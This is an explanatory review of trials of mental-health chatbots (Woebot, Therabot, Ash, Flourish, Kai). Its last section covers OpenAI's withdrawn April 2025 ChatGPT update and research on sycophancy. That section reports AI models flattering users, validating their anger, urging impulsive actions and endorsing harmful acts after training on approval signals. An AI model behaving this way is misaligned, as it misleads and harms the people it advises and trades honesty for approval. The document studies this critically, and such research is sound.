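Hawke, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, describe a later four-week trial that set Woebot a tougher comparison, group CBT led by clinicians. Woebot was noninferior, meaning that it was not worse than the group CBT by more than a margin set in advance. In 2023 the company also tried adding generative AI. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a two-week trial that randomly assigned 160 adults to Woebot with generative elements or to the rule-based version.

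Woebot's app nevertheless closed on June 30, 2025. The company had announced this by email in April, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). In 2021 the FDA had given the company's product for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but is not an authorization. Darcy blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, as Aguilar (2025) reports in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*. The agency had also given no guidance on how to test products built on large language models. Her remaining team of nine moved on to a product that would avoid FDA review.

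### Therabot's trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College began developing Therabot in 2019. They trained it on therapy dialogues their team had written, mostly in the style of CBT. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025), published in *NEJM AI* in March, reports Therabot's first randomized trial.

The researchers used social media advertisements to recruit 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Many had more than one of these problems. They were randomly assigned, 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. For four weeks, the app prompted the Therabot group every day to chat. The group could keep using it without prompts for another four weeks, and after that the waitlist group got access too.

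Dartmouth's press release, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, describes the participants as people with diagnosed disorders. But according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, they had reported their own symptoms. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* says that those in the eating-disorder group were at raised risk of an eating disorder but did not have an established one.

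The press release highlights how far scores fell among Therabot users. How much more they fell than in the waitlist group is a better guide to the chatbot's effect. *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, The Mental Elf's independent appraisal of the trial, gives the figures for both groups. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Problem | Average fall among Therabot users | Advantage over waitlist, 4 weeks | Advantage over waitlist, 8 weeks |
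|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 51% | 3.50 points | 3.71 points |
| Generalized anxiety | 31% | d = 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) | d = 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Concerns about weight | 19% | d = 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | d = 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

By week eight, the PHQ-9 scores of Therabot users with depression had fallen by 7.93 points. If that was a 51% drop, they had started at about 15.5. The scores of people on the waitlist fell by 4.22 points, or about 27% if they had started at the same level. People without access to Therabot therefore improved more than half as much as its users did, and the trial supports attributing only the 3.71-point difference to Therabot.

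That is still a substantial benefit. It is smaller than the 5 points that researchers usually count as meaningful, but that threshold is for one person's change, so a better comparison is the share of each group that improved by at least 5 points. If the changes followed a bell curve, the averages and standard deviations at four weeks give a rough estimate of about 57% of Therabot users and 35% of the waitlist group. On that estimate, between four and five people would need to use Therabot for one more of them to improve by that much than would have on the waitlist.

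As in any waitlist trial, participants' hope that the chatbot would help may account for part of the gap between the groups, especially since they rated their own symptoms. People on a waitlist may also put off other steps that would have helped. The Mental Elf points out that about 27% of participants were already receiving other treatment, including 17 who were receiving both medication and psychotherapy. Randomization should have spread these people fairly evenly between the groups.

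Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, called the results comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy", according to Dartmouth. The trial had no therapy group, so the comparison rests on results from other studies. In the trial by Dunn and colleagues, for example, the PHQ-9 scores of patients who received CBT fell by about 8 points, almost the same as with Therabot. But those patients were more depressed at the start and mostly came from public waiting lists for therapy, and their scores might have changed quite differently without treatment. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial comparing Therabot with an active control and with in-person therapy of similar length.

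On average, people sent Therabot 260 messages, used it on 24 days and spent 6.18 hours with it. They rated their therapeutic alliance, meaning their bond with the chatbot and their agreement with it on goals and tasks, at an average of 3.59 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers considered this similar to outpatients' ratings of human therapists.

Staff reviewed Therabot's messages after it sent them. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested a supervised chatbot, and the results may not hold for an unsupervised one. The lead author, psychiatrist Michael Heinz, said at the time that no generative AI was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health.

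The main outcomes were all symptoms, and the secondary ones were alliance, use and satisfaction. None measured well-being, daily functioning or relationships with other people, so the trial did not directly test the press release's claim that users with depression improved in "overall well-being". Jacobson was surprised that people treated the software almost like a friend, and they often turned to it in the middle of the night. Measuring relationships would have been especially useful for finding out whether they also saw more or less of their human friends.

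As of August 2026, Therabot was still available only in approved research studies, according to Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). Heinz could not say whether or when it would reach the market.

### Ash: improvement without a control group

Many companies publish figures from their own users without a control group. A pilot study of Slingshot AI's chatbot Ash is one of the more careful examples. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* reports on 305 adults (299 in another version of the analysis) who used Ash in 2025 and whose last assessment was at ten weeks. Two of its four authors worked for Slingshot, and a third held shares in the company.

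The average PHQ-9 score fell from 15.5 at the start to 10.8 at six weeks and 10.2 at ten weeks. By the usual formula, the effect at ten weeks was large (d = 0.93). But this d compares users with their own earlier scores, so it can't be compared directly with the d from a randomized trial, which is measured against a control group.

Therabot's waitlist group gives a rough idea of how Ash users might have done without Ash. Those people had also answered social media advertisements, and they probably started out about as depressed. Their scores fell by 4.2 points in eight weeks with no chatbot. Ash users' scores fell by 4.7 points in six weeks and 5.3 points in ten. Ash may have helped a great deal or hardly at all, since people in the two studies could have differed in many ways.

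Scores could have fallen without Ash's help. To enter the study, people had to score at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7. A woman with little anxiety whose PHQ-9 score usually stays within a couple of points of 9 would get in only if she filled in the form during a bad week, and her next score would probably be lower whether or not she opened the app. Other users may have recovered on their own or through other treatment; 24% were in psychotherapy and 36% were taking psychiatric medication.

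Missing data is another problem. The researchers could include only people with at least one follow-up assessment, and only 160 of the 305 filled in the PHQ-9 at ten weeks. They found no significant sign that missing answers had distorted the results, but they could not know how the people who hadn't answered felt.

Results also varied widely around the average. A statistical model that grouped users by how they changed over time classed 48% as "non-responders". Among those who did improve, heavier users of Ash improved more. More use may help, but it is equally possible that people keep using an app when they are already feeling better and give up when it isn't working.

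Ash's researchers asked about more aspects of users' lives than Therabot's did. Users reported less loneliness, more support from others, and spending time with someone from outside their household 2.1 times a week at ten weeks, up from 1.4. These are good outcomes to track in an AI counselor because they would show if it was replacing human company. But the study had no control group, so these changes are no better evidence of Ash's effect than the fall in PHQ-9 scores.

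### What the trials show together

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* (2023) pooled 15 randomized trials and found that chatbots reduced depression (g = 0.64, confidence interval 0.17 to 1.12). The average effect on well-being was half as large (g = 0.32), and its interval, from −0.13 to 0.78, is compatible with both no effect and a fairly large benefit. The two intervals overlap so much that the analysis does not show that chatbots improve well-being less than they reduce depression.

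Two newer meta-analyses leave well-being out of their pooled results. Zhang and colleagues, in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (2025), covered 14 trials of generative chatbots and deliberately excluded positive outcomes such as well-being. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (2026) covered 29 trials of CBT chatbots in adults with at least mild symptoms. In the table, a positive number means the chatbot group had fewer symptoms than the control group.

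| Chatbots and outcome | Average effect (95% confidence interval) | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generative, all symptoms | 0.30 (0.004 to 0.59) | −0.85 to 1.67 |
| Generative, depression | 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96) | −0.51 to 1.54 |
| CBT, depression after treatment | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | −0.13 to 1.23 |
| CBT, depression at follow-up | 0.32 (0.09 to 0.55) | −0.29 to 0.93 |
| CBT, anxiety after treatment | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) | −0.15 to 0.67 |

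The prediction interval shows where the true effect would probably lie in a new trial of the same general kind, while the confidence interval concerns only the average effect across all trials. A health service choosing a chatbot needs the prediction interval because it will use one particular product with its own patients.

A prediction interval is wider because it includes real differences between trials. It is roughly

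average ± 2 × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the uncertainty about the average and τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects from one trial to another. For CBT chatbots and depression, the published intervals imply an SE of about 0.07 and a τ of about 0.32. More trials of the same kind would shrink the SE, but they would leave τ about where it is. Even with a thousand trials, the prediction interval would still be wide, because some chatbots really do help some groups more than others.

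For generative chatbots, effects vary so much between trials that the average is a poor guide to any one product. If the true effects follow a bell curve, roughly three in ten would be zero or worse. This variation is not surprising, because the 14 trials Zhang and colleagues combined included Therabot, a 20-minute chat with the companion app Replika, chatbots for practicing spoken English, and ChatGPT answering patients' questions before surgery. Chatbots meant mainly for company or emotional support did better than those built for a specific task, but with only 14 trials, other differences could easily explain this.

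The quality of the trials is also a reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues rated none of the 14 as having a low risk of bias. The 2026 analysis of CBT chatbots rated the certainty of its evidence as low or very low. It also found that at follow-up the advantage was smaller for depression and no longer significant for anxiety. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, also reports that a chatbot did not help with either problem around pregnancy and birth.

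A few chatbot trials do measure well-being. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention*, another meta-analysis, lists the questionnaires its trials used. Most are symptom scales, but the list also includes the WHO-5, Diener's Flourishing Scale and a life satisfaction scale.

### Why trials use symptom scores

One good reason to use symptom scores in trials is that many researchers already use the same ones. Woebot, Therabot and Ash all have PHQ-9 results, and so do antidepressants and human therapists. Readers can therefore see that Ash's users improved only slightly more than people on Therabot's waitlist. If each company chose its own measure of a good life, nobody could make such comparisons, and a company could pick whichever measure made its product look best.

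A change in PHQ-9 score also has a fairly clear clinical meaning, unlike changes on some other symptom scales. The Mental Elf notes that the anxiety and weight-concern scales in the Therabot trial have no established threshold for a meaningful change. Readers can see that Therabot had a large effect on anxiety relative to the usual spread of scores, but can't easily tell how much users' daily lives changed.

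Symptom scores can also change within the few weeks that most chatbot trials last, while a sense of purpose or a circle of friends may take a year to build. And depression is bad in itself, so someone who can sleep and concentrate again has gained something important even if she is still lonely.

These are reasons to keep measuring symptoms, but they don't justify measuring only symptoms. A total symptom score can fall because appetite and restlessness improve while mood stays low, as may have happened with Woebot. It also doesn't measure whether a person who spent six hours with a chatbot saw more or less of her friends. Adding a few questions about this takes little effort. Fitzpatrick and colleagues included 20 items on positive and negative feelings in their small 2017 trial, and only those items showed that the students' feelings had hardly changed.

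## The Flourish and Kai trials: chatbots tested on well-being

In two randomized trials of university students published in 2026, researchers tested whether a purpose-built chatbot can raise well-being. Earlier trials, even when pooled, had not settled this. Students who used an app called Flourish reported slightly higher well-being than a waitlist group, but no fewer symptoms. Students who used a chatbot called Kai did better than a waitlist group on both well-being and symptoms.

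### How the Flourish app works

Flourish is a phone app built around a chatbot named Sunnie, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini during the trial. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, describe how a user moves through it:

1. She records how she feels.
2. Sunnie talks with her about it, helping her to savor good news or to see bad news in another light.
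3. Sunnie suggests something to do, such as paying someone a compliment, listing three good things or walking outdoors.
4. Each week the app sums up her moods, so that she can decide what to try next.

The app also awards badges and counts streaks, as many apps do to keep people coming back. But its designers want Sunnie to encourage contact with other people, and several of its activities involve friends or classmates.

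In fall 2024, the researchers recruited 486 undergraduates from two US universities and a community college. They did not select students for distress. Survey software randomly assigned each student to the Flourish app or to a waitlist for six weeks. The researchers told the app group to use Flourish on at least two days a week, and all students earned course credit for filling in surveys.

### Small gains in well-being and none in symptoms

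The table shows how much each group's average changed between the first survey and week six. The app's advantage is the gap between those two changes, divided by the standard deviation at the start. The p-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if the app made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05.

| Measure (range) | Change with app | Change on waitlist | App's advantage (standard deviations) | p |
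|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings (0–36) | +0.45 | −1.27 | 0.26 | .020 |
| Loneliness (3–9, lower is better) | −0.48 | −0.20 | 0.17 | .040 |
| Belonging on campus (0–10) | +0.47 | +0.07 | 0.19 | .032 |
| Closeness to the university (1–7) | +0.27 | +0.07 | 0.14 | .072 |
| Resilience (6–30) | +0.64 | −0.31 | 0.21 | .036 |
| Mindfulness (0–30) | −0.24 | −1.74 | 0.25 | .037 |
| Diener's Flourishing Scale (8–56) | +0.33 | −0.63 | 0.15 | .030 |
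| Negative feelings (0–36, lower is better) | −0.55 | −0.50 | 0.01 | .933 |

The app also had no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or students' confidence in their academic abilities.

These gains are small. The difference on the Flourishing Scale is about one point, which is one step up on one of its eight questions. Positive feelings improved most clearly, with the app group ahead by d = 0.33 at week six. The table shows a smaller advantage because that group had started slightly ahead. Students with the app felt calmer than before, but their energy did not change significantly.

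### Boosting and buffering

Cachia and colleagues distinguish two ways a treated group can do better than a comparison group. In boosting, people improve from their own starting point, as with belonging, which rose among app users and barely changed on the waitlist. In buffering, people hold steady while the comparison group declines, as happened with mindfulness, which here means paying attention to the present moment.

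A study without a control group cannot show whether an app buffers its users against a decline. Mindfulness dipped slightly even among Flourish users, so a researcher who followed only them might have concluded that the app did nothing. The comparison with the waitlist suggests that the app protected them from a larger drop during a term of midterms and deadlines.

But evidence of buffering depends on a sound control group. If some students gave gloomier answers because they were disappointed to be on the waitlist, the app would seem to protect against a decline that the waitlist itself had caused. The data also do not always show whether the app prevented a decline or improved well-being. For positive feelings as a whole, the difference between the groups was significant, but neither group's change was significant on its own.

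### Weaknesses of the Flourish trial

Six of the eight p-values in the table fall between .020 and .040. The more outcomes researchers test, the more likely some are to look significant by chance. The simplest correction divides .05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about .006 for eight outcomes. None of the eight trends meets it. Cachia and colleagues mention a correction only for their tests of whether the app helped some kinds of students more than others. The gap in positive feelings at week six has a p-value of .002, so the evidence for it is stronger than for the other results.

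The results still shouldn't be dismissed as luck. If the app did nothing, fewer than one in eight outcomes should reach significance on average, and here six did. But the six are not independent, because a student in a good mood on survey day may rate her friendships, resilience and purpose in life more highly.

The waitlist control is a larger problem, especially because the instructions described Flourish to the app group as a "science-based well-being app", so students could tell what was supposed to improve. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the app's content from the effects of feeling supported or giving the expected answers. At the end, 58% of students' comments on using the app mentioned better overall well-being, but students who hoped the app would help might have written that anyway.

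Two of the six researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and holds shares. The three who led recruitment and data collection reported no conflicts of interest. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data and code, so other researchers can check the analysis.

The researchers asked students to use the app at least two days a week, but only 43% did so throughout. The paper gives an average of 3.49 days a week, though its figures for each two-week period add up to about 16 days in six weeks, or 2.6 a week.

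### Kai against group therapy and a waitlist

Kai works inside WhatsApp and iMessage. It helps users set intentions in the morning and look back on the day in the evening. They can also chat freely or do exercises drawn from CBT, mindfulness training and positive psychology.

In April 2026, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues published *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* in *JAMA Network Open*, reporting a 12-week trial with 995 Israeli university students in distress. The researchers randomly assigned 336 students to Kai, 331 to group therapy and 328 to a waitlist. The therapy groups each had a psychologist and about 20 students, met weekly for 90 minutes, and used much the same mix of methods as Kai.

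A second report on the trial, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues' *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026), covers 977 students instead of 995 but has very similar results. It also gives each group's average scores, which show which groups improved and which got worse. The changes in the table come from this second report. The advantages come from the original analysis, except those for life satisfaction, which come from ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

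| Measure | Change with Kai | Change in group therapy | Change on waitlist | Kai's advantage over group therapy | Kai's advantage over waitlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD-7 (lower is better) | −0.91 | +1.18 | +1.16 | 2.17 (1.67 to 2.67) | 2.15 (1.65 to 2.65) |
| PHQ-9 (lower is better) | −0.92 | −0.27 | +0.99 | Not significant | 1.99 (1.35 to 2.63) |
| WHO-5 (higher is better) | +6.54 | +0.71 | −2.56 | 5.72 (2.71 to 8.73) | 9.16 (6.14 to 12.18) |
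| Life satisfaction (higher is better) | +1.03 | +0.02 | −1.47 | 1.19 (0.23 to 2.14) | 2.58 (1.62 to 3.54) |

Kai's advantage over the waitlist was larger for well-being (about 0.6 standard deviations) than for anxiety or depression (about 0.4 each). Three months after the program ended, the Kai group still scored 10.13 points better on the WHO-5 and 2.08 points better on the GAD-7. About 35% of each group had stopped responding by then, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

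More than half of Kai's advantage over the waitlist in anxiety came from the waitlist group getting worse. Kai users' anxiety fell by less than one point on a scale of 21. Only about a quarter of the WHO-5 gap came from the waitlist's decline, so in Cachia and colleagues' terms, Kai mostly buffered students against anxiety but boosted their well-being. Even the WHO-5 gain was modest, as the average Kai user moved up only one or two steps in total across its five questions. Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told The Washington Times (2026) that it was unclear whether people actually felt less depressed or anxious.

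The most anxious students changed more than the averages suggest. HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that, among students who started in the clinical range for anxiety, 57.9% of Kai users had left it by week 12, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waitlist. The waitlist figure is surprisingly low, given how much Therabot's waitlist group improved without the chatbot. Shoshani notes that the trial ran during a prolonged period of stress in Israel, which may explain why so few recovered. Yet symptoms of post-traumatic stress eased slightly in all three groups, which national stress does not easily explain.

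This particular group therapy was also easy to beat. It did no better than the waitlist on anxiety, and with 20 people in the room, each student had only a few minutes per session to talk about their own problems.

### Kai's human team and company ties

During the trial, software scanned messages for signs of acute distress and gave out crisis line numbers. Licensed clinicians reviewed flagged conversations and could contact the student. A press release on EurekAlert! describes a support team available around the clock. ReachMD reports that there were no serious adverse events, and that distress rose briefly in four Kai users and five people in group therapy. As with Therabot, the results may not hold for the same chatbot without staff support.

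Shoshani is a professor at Reichman University and chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company that makes the chatbot. A research assistant with no connection to the company randomly assigned the participants. The second report describes the trial as preregistered but gives April 10, 2025 as the start of data collection. ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), the trial's entry in a public registry, gives the registration date as May 12. The entry lists six main outcomes, but the abstract of the published trial omits one of them, substance use. Late registration makes it harder to rule out that researchers adjusted their plans after seeing early data, although nothing published suggests that they did.

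Neither the WHO-5 nor the life satisfaction score shows what happened to students' relationships. The loneliest students spent about 124 minutes a week with Kai, twice as long as the least lonely, and their anxiety, depression and well-being improved more. But the researchers used loneliness only to predict who would benefit and did not report whether it changed. The Flourish trial did track loneliness and found that it fell slightly more with the app. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Kai users became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy. They may no longer have needed it, but some may have put off treatment that would have helped them more.

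### Why symptoms improved in only one trial

Taken at face value, the Flourish result fits Keyes's view that well-being and illness lie on separate scales, because one changed without the other. The Kai result fits either separate scales or a single one, especially since the WHO-5 and the PHQ-9 overlap so much. But the trials differed in several ways that could by themselves explain the contrast.

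Cachia and colleagues suggest that their students had few symptoms to begin with. Students could enter the Kai trial, by contrast, only if they scored above a threshold for anxiety or depression on a short screening form. This is probably part of the explanation, but Flourish users did have room to improve, since their negative feelings started at about 13 out of 36. Those scores fell no faster than the waitlist group's. The researchers also did not find that the app worked differently for students who began with worse mental health, though the trial may have been too small to detect a difference.

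Kai users also spent far more time with their chatbot, averaging 83 minutes a week, which over 12 weeks would come to almost 17 hours. Flourish users spent roughly 5 to 20 minutes a week, or two hours at most over the whole trial. In the Kai trial, students who sent more messages improved more, but as with Ash, heavier use may not have caused the improvement.

The programs also differed in content. Kai's plans were mainly exercises for stress, anxiety and low mood, with positive psychology added, while Flourish focused on good experiences and social connection. But symptoms can still fall when a treatment focuses on the positive, as the trials of Positive Affect Treatment showed.

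Students in the Kai trial's therapy groups attended 10.3 sessions on average, or about 15 hours, and learned many of the same techniques as Kai users, but their anxiety still rose. Hours of suitable content were therefore not enough by themselves to lower anxiety. Kai may have helped because it gave each student individual attention, or because students could use it at any time, such as midnight before an exam. Shoshani favors the second explanation.

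Students' expectations could produce the same pattern. Those who had just received a "well-being app" might rate their well-being higher without changing their symptom ratings, while distressed students who had received a new AI for emotional support might expect it to help with everything. Two older trials, which compared MYLO, a chatbot that helps students work through problems, with ELIZA, the keyword program from the 1960s, suggest how much a control group can matter. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, pooled the two trials and found no reliable advantage for MYLO on depression or anxiety. The intervals were wide enough to include a moderate benefit, but chatbots in the same review did clearly better than waitlists and other weak controls.

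### A trial that could separate the explanations

Researchers could recruit students with and without high distress and randomly assign them to a program aimed at symptoms or one aimed at well-being. The same chatbot would deliver both programs, and half of each group would use it daily and half twice a week. Another group would get an equally friendly chatbot with no therapeutic exercises, introduced with the same promises. Before starting, all students would say how much they expected to improve. Afterwards, interviewers who did not know which group each student was in would assess both symptoms and well-being.

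| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Distress at the start | Both programs lower symptoms in distressed students and barely change them in the rest |
| Time spent | Daily use lowers symptoms more than twice-weekly use, whatever the program |
| Content | The symptom program lowers symptoms more, and the well-being program raises well-being more |
| Hope and attention | The chatbot without exercises does as well as either program |

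Such a trial would have to be large, because two chatbots are likely to differ less than a chatbot and a waitlist. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d at the usual .05 level, each side of a comparison needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. For d = 0.2, about the size of the gains in the Flourish trial, that is 392 on each side. If 35% left before the last survey, as in the Kai trial, researchers would need to recruit about 600.

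Existing plans and trials cover parts of this design. The Kai registration includes a second experiment, which compares the chatbot with individual counseling. That is a stronger comparison than a group of 20, but students could still expect more from one than the other. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, which compared two chatbots. They randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone, and measured depression, anxiety and well-being. Depression and anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups, and the researchers called for a larger and longer trial. With about 60 people per group, their trial could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.5 or larger.

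## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: user approval and engagement as the target

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the company later said that far more of them were asking for deeply personal advice than a year before. Trials since then have tested whether the replies people like also help them. Other studies have examined whether people who use a mental health chatbot more also improve more.

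### How OpenAI trained, tested and withdrew the update

The update changed GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

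Before the launch, the company checked the new version in four ways:

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of tasks, such as math, coding and chat | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | No test for sycophancy |
| A/B test (some users get the new version) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |
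| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Whether the model seemed helpful and respectful in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

None of the expert testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone. OpenAI released the update despite their unease because the numbers were good.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It was validating users' doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

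The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If training has pushed a model too far toward winning approval, a test that measures approval will show the fault as an improvement. The expert testers used a different standard, which is probably why they noticed something was off.

How much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback contributed is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account describes no experiment that removed one change at a time. Afterwards, the company added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behavior even when A/B tests looked good.

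### How rewarding approval produces sycophancy

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT at midnight that he is about to send his boss a furious resignation letter. One possible reply sympathizes and suggests waiting until morning. Another calls the letter brave. The developer scores both replies on a main reward signal and on predicted approval, then takes a weighted average. With invented numbers, it could look like this:

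| Reply | Main signal | Predicted approval | Average if approval counts for 10% | Average if approval counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests waiting | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Praises the letter | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

In this example, the flattering reply wins once approval counts for more than about 43% of the total. If approval starts at 10% and three separate changes each add 15 points, no single change is enough on its own, but all three together bring it to 55%. Something similar may explain how OpenAI's changes could look harmless individually but cause trouble together.

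A thumbs-down on code is useful because it usually means that the code failed. On personal advice, it may mean only that the user didn't like hearing it. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on such signals teaches models to confuse empathy with endorsement. A counselor can tell a client that his anger makes sense without agreeing that he should send an angry letter, but if raters prefer agreement, the model learns to offer both empathy and agreement.

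Anderson and colleagues also describe the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which earlier action led to a later result. The man may regret his resignation three weeks later, after dozens of other conversations and events. Even if the developer found out, tracing the regret to one reply would be hard. A click comes within seconds and can be traced to a particular reply, so training tends to rely on clicks.

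### Flattering advice gets better ratings

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and chose only posts where the forum's readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The human rate for comparison was 0% because of how the posts were chosen.

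They also gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. When the models took a clear side, they endorsed the act 47% of the time, but most replies took no clear side. The typical model took a side on 1,432 statements, so it openly endorsed the harmful act in roughly one reply in ten.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a sycophantic version and half got one that did not simply take their side. On seven-point scales, the sycophantic group rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than the other group did. Their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.75).

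Yet participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), its quality ratings were about 9% higher. A company that A/B tested the two chatbots on ratings and return visits would have chosen the sycophantic one.

It is harder to say whether that choice would have harmed users. The researchers asked people what they intended to do right after one conversation, but did not check whether anyone later apologized. Nobody had independently judged the 800 conflicts, so some of these people may have had nothing to apologize for. Two of the experiments avoided this second problem by having people imagine themselves in conflicts that Reddit readers had already judged, and the effects were larger. But the comparison reply in those experiments told people they were in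 the wrong, so some of the difference may have come from honest criticism rather than flattery.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared flattery with neutrality and followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them or no chatbot. The three chatbots ran on the same model with different instructions. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

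Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it than users of the neutral one did, found the conversations more helpful, and felt better after them. But compared with the neutral group, they felt no more understood by other people, were no more open to being wrong, and had no better general mood. They were also less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20), although they spent just as much time with others.

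Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people began to judge their friends against a chatbot that understood them without effort. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other humans than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. The narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in social satisfaction, but this kind of analysis cannot establish causation.

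The drop is small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so another team should try to replicate it. The researchers also chose topics in which the user was doing or considering something unwise, so flattery had more chance to do harm than in everyday chat. On the other hand, the chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations, and three weeks is short compared with how long many people use ChatGPT. The trial included people who used no chatbot, but as Ruan and colleagues point out, its main comparisons are between the sycophantic and neutral versions. Those comparisons cannot show whether talking to a neutral chatbot is better than talking to none.

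A questionnaire about mood alone would have missed the difference between the two chatbots. A question about users' relationships picked it up.

### Why longer feedback and more choice may not be enough

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the April update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead. But in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people kept rating the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful for the full three weeks, so collecting the same kind of rating over a longer period would still have favored it.

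OpenAI also promised to let users choose among several personalities. Ibrahim and colleagues tested such a choice with 500 people, who each had three-turn conversations with the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who picked the other chatbots to say that theirs gave the most useful advice. Because the conversations were so short, people were choosing on first impressions, and labels or warnings might have changed their choices.

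By August 2025, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that the new model was less sycophantic and less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. It also said that the company does not aim to hold people's attention or measure success by time spent or clicks. That spring, OpenAI had looked at usage patterns, among other results, in its A/B tests. A company can track such figures without making them its goal, but good user metrics had just led OpenAI to launch a bad update. Reducing sycophancy can also lower user approval. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when ChatGPT was too flattering and again when it became colder.

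### Following advice, feeling close and depending on a chatbot

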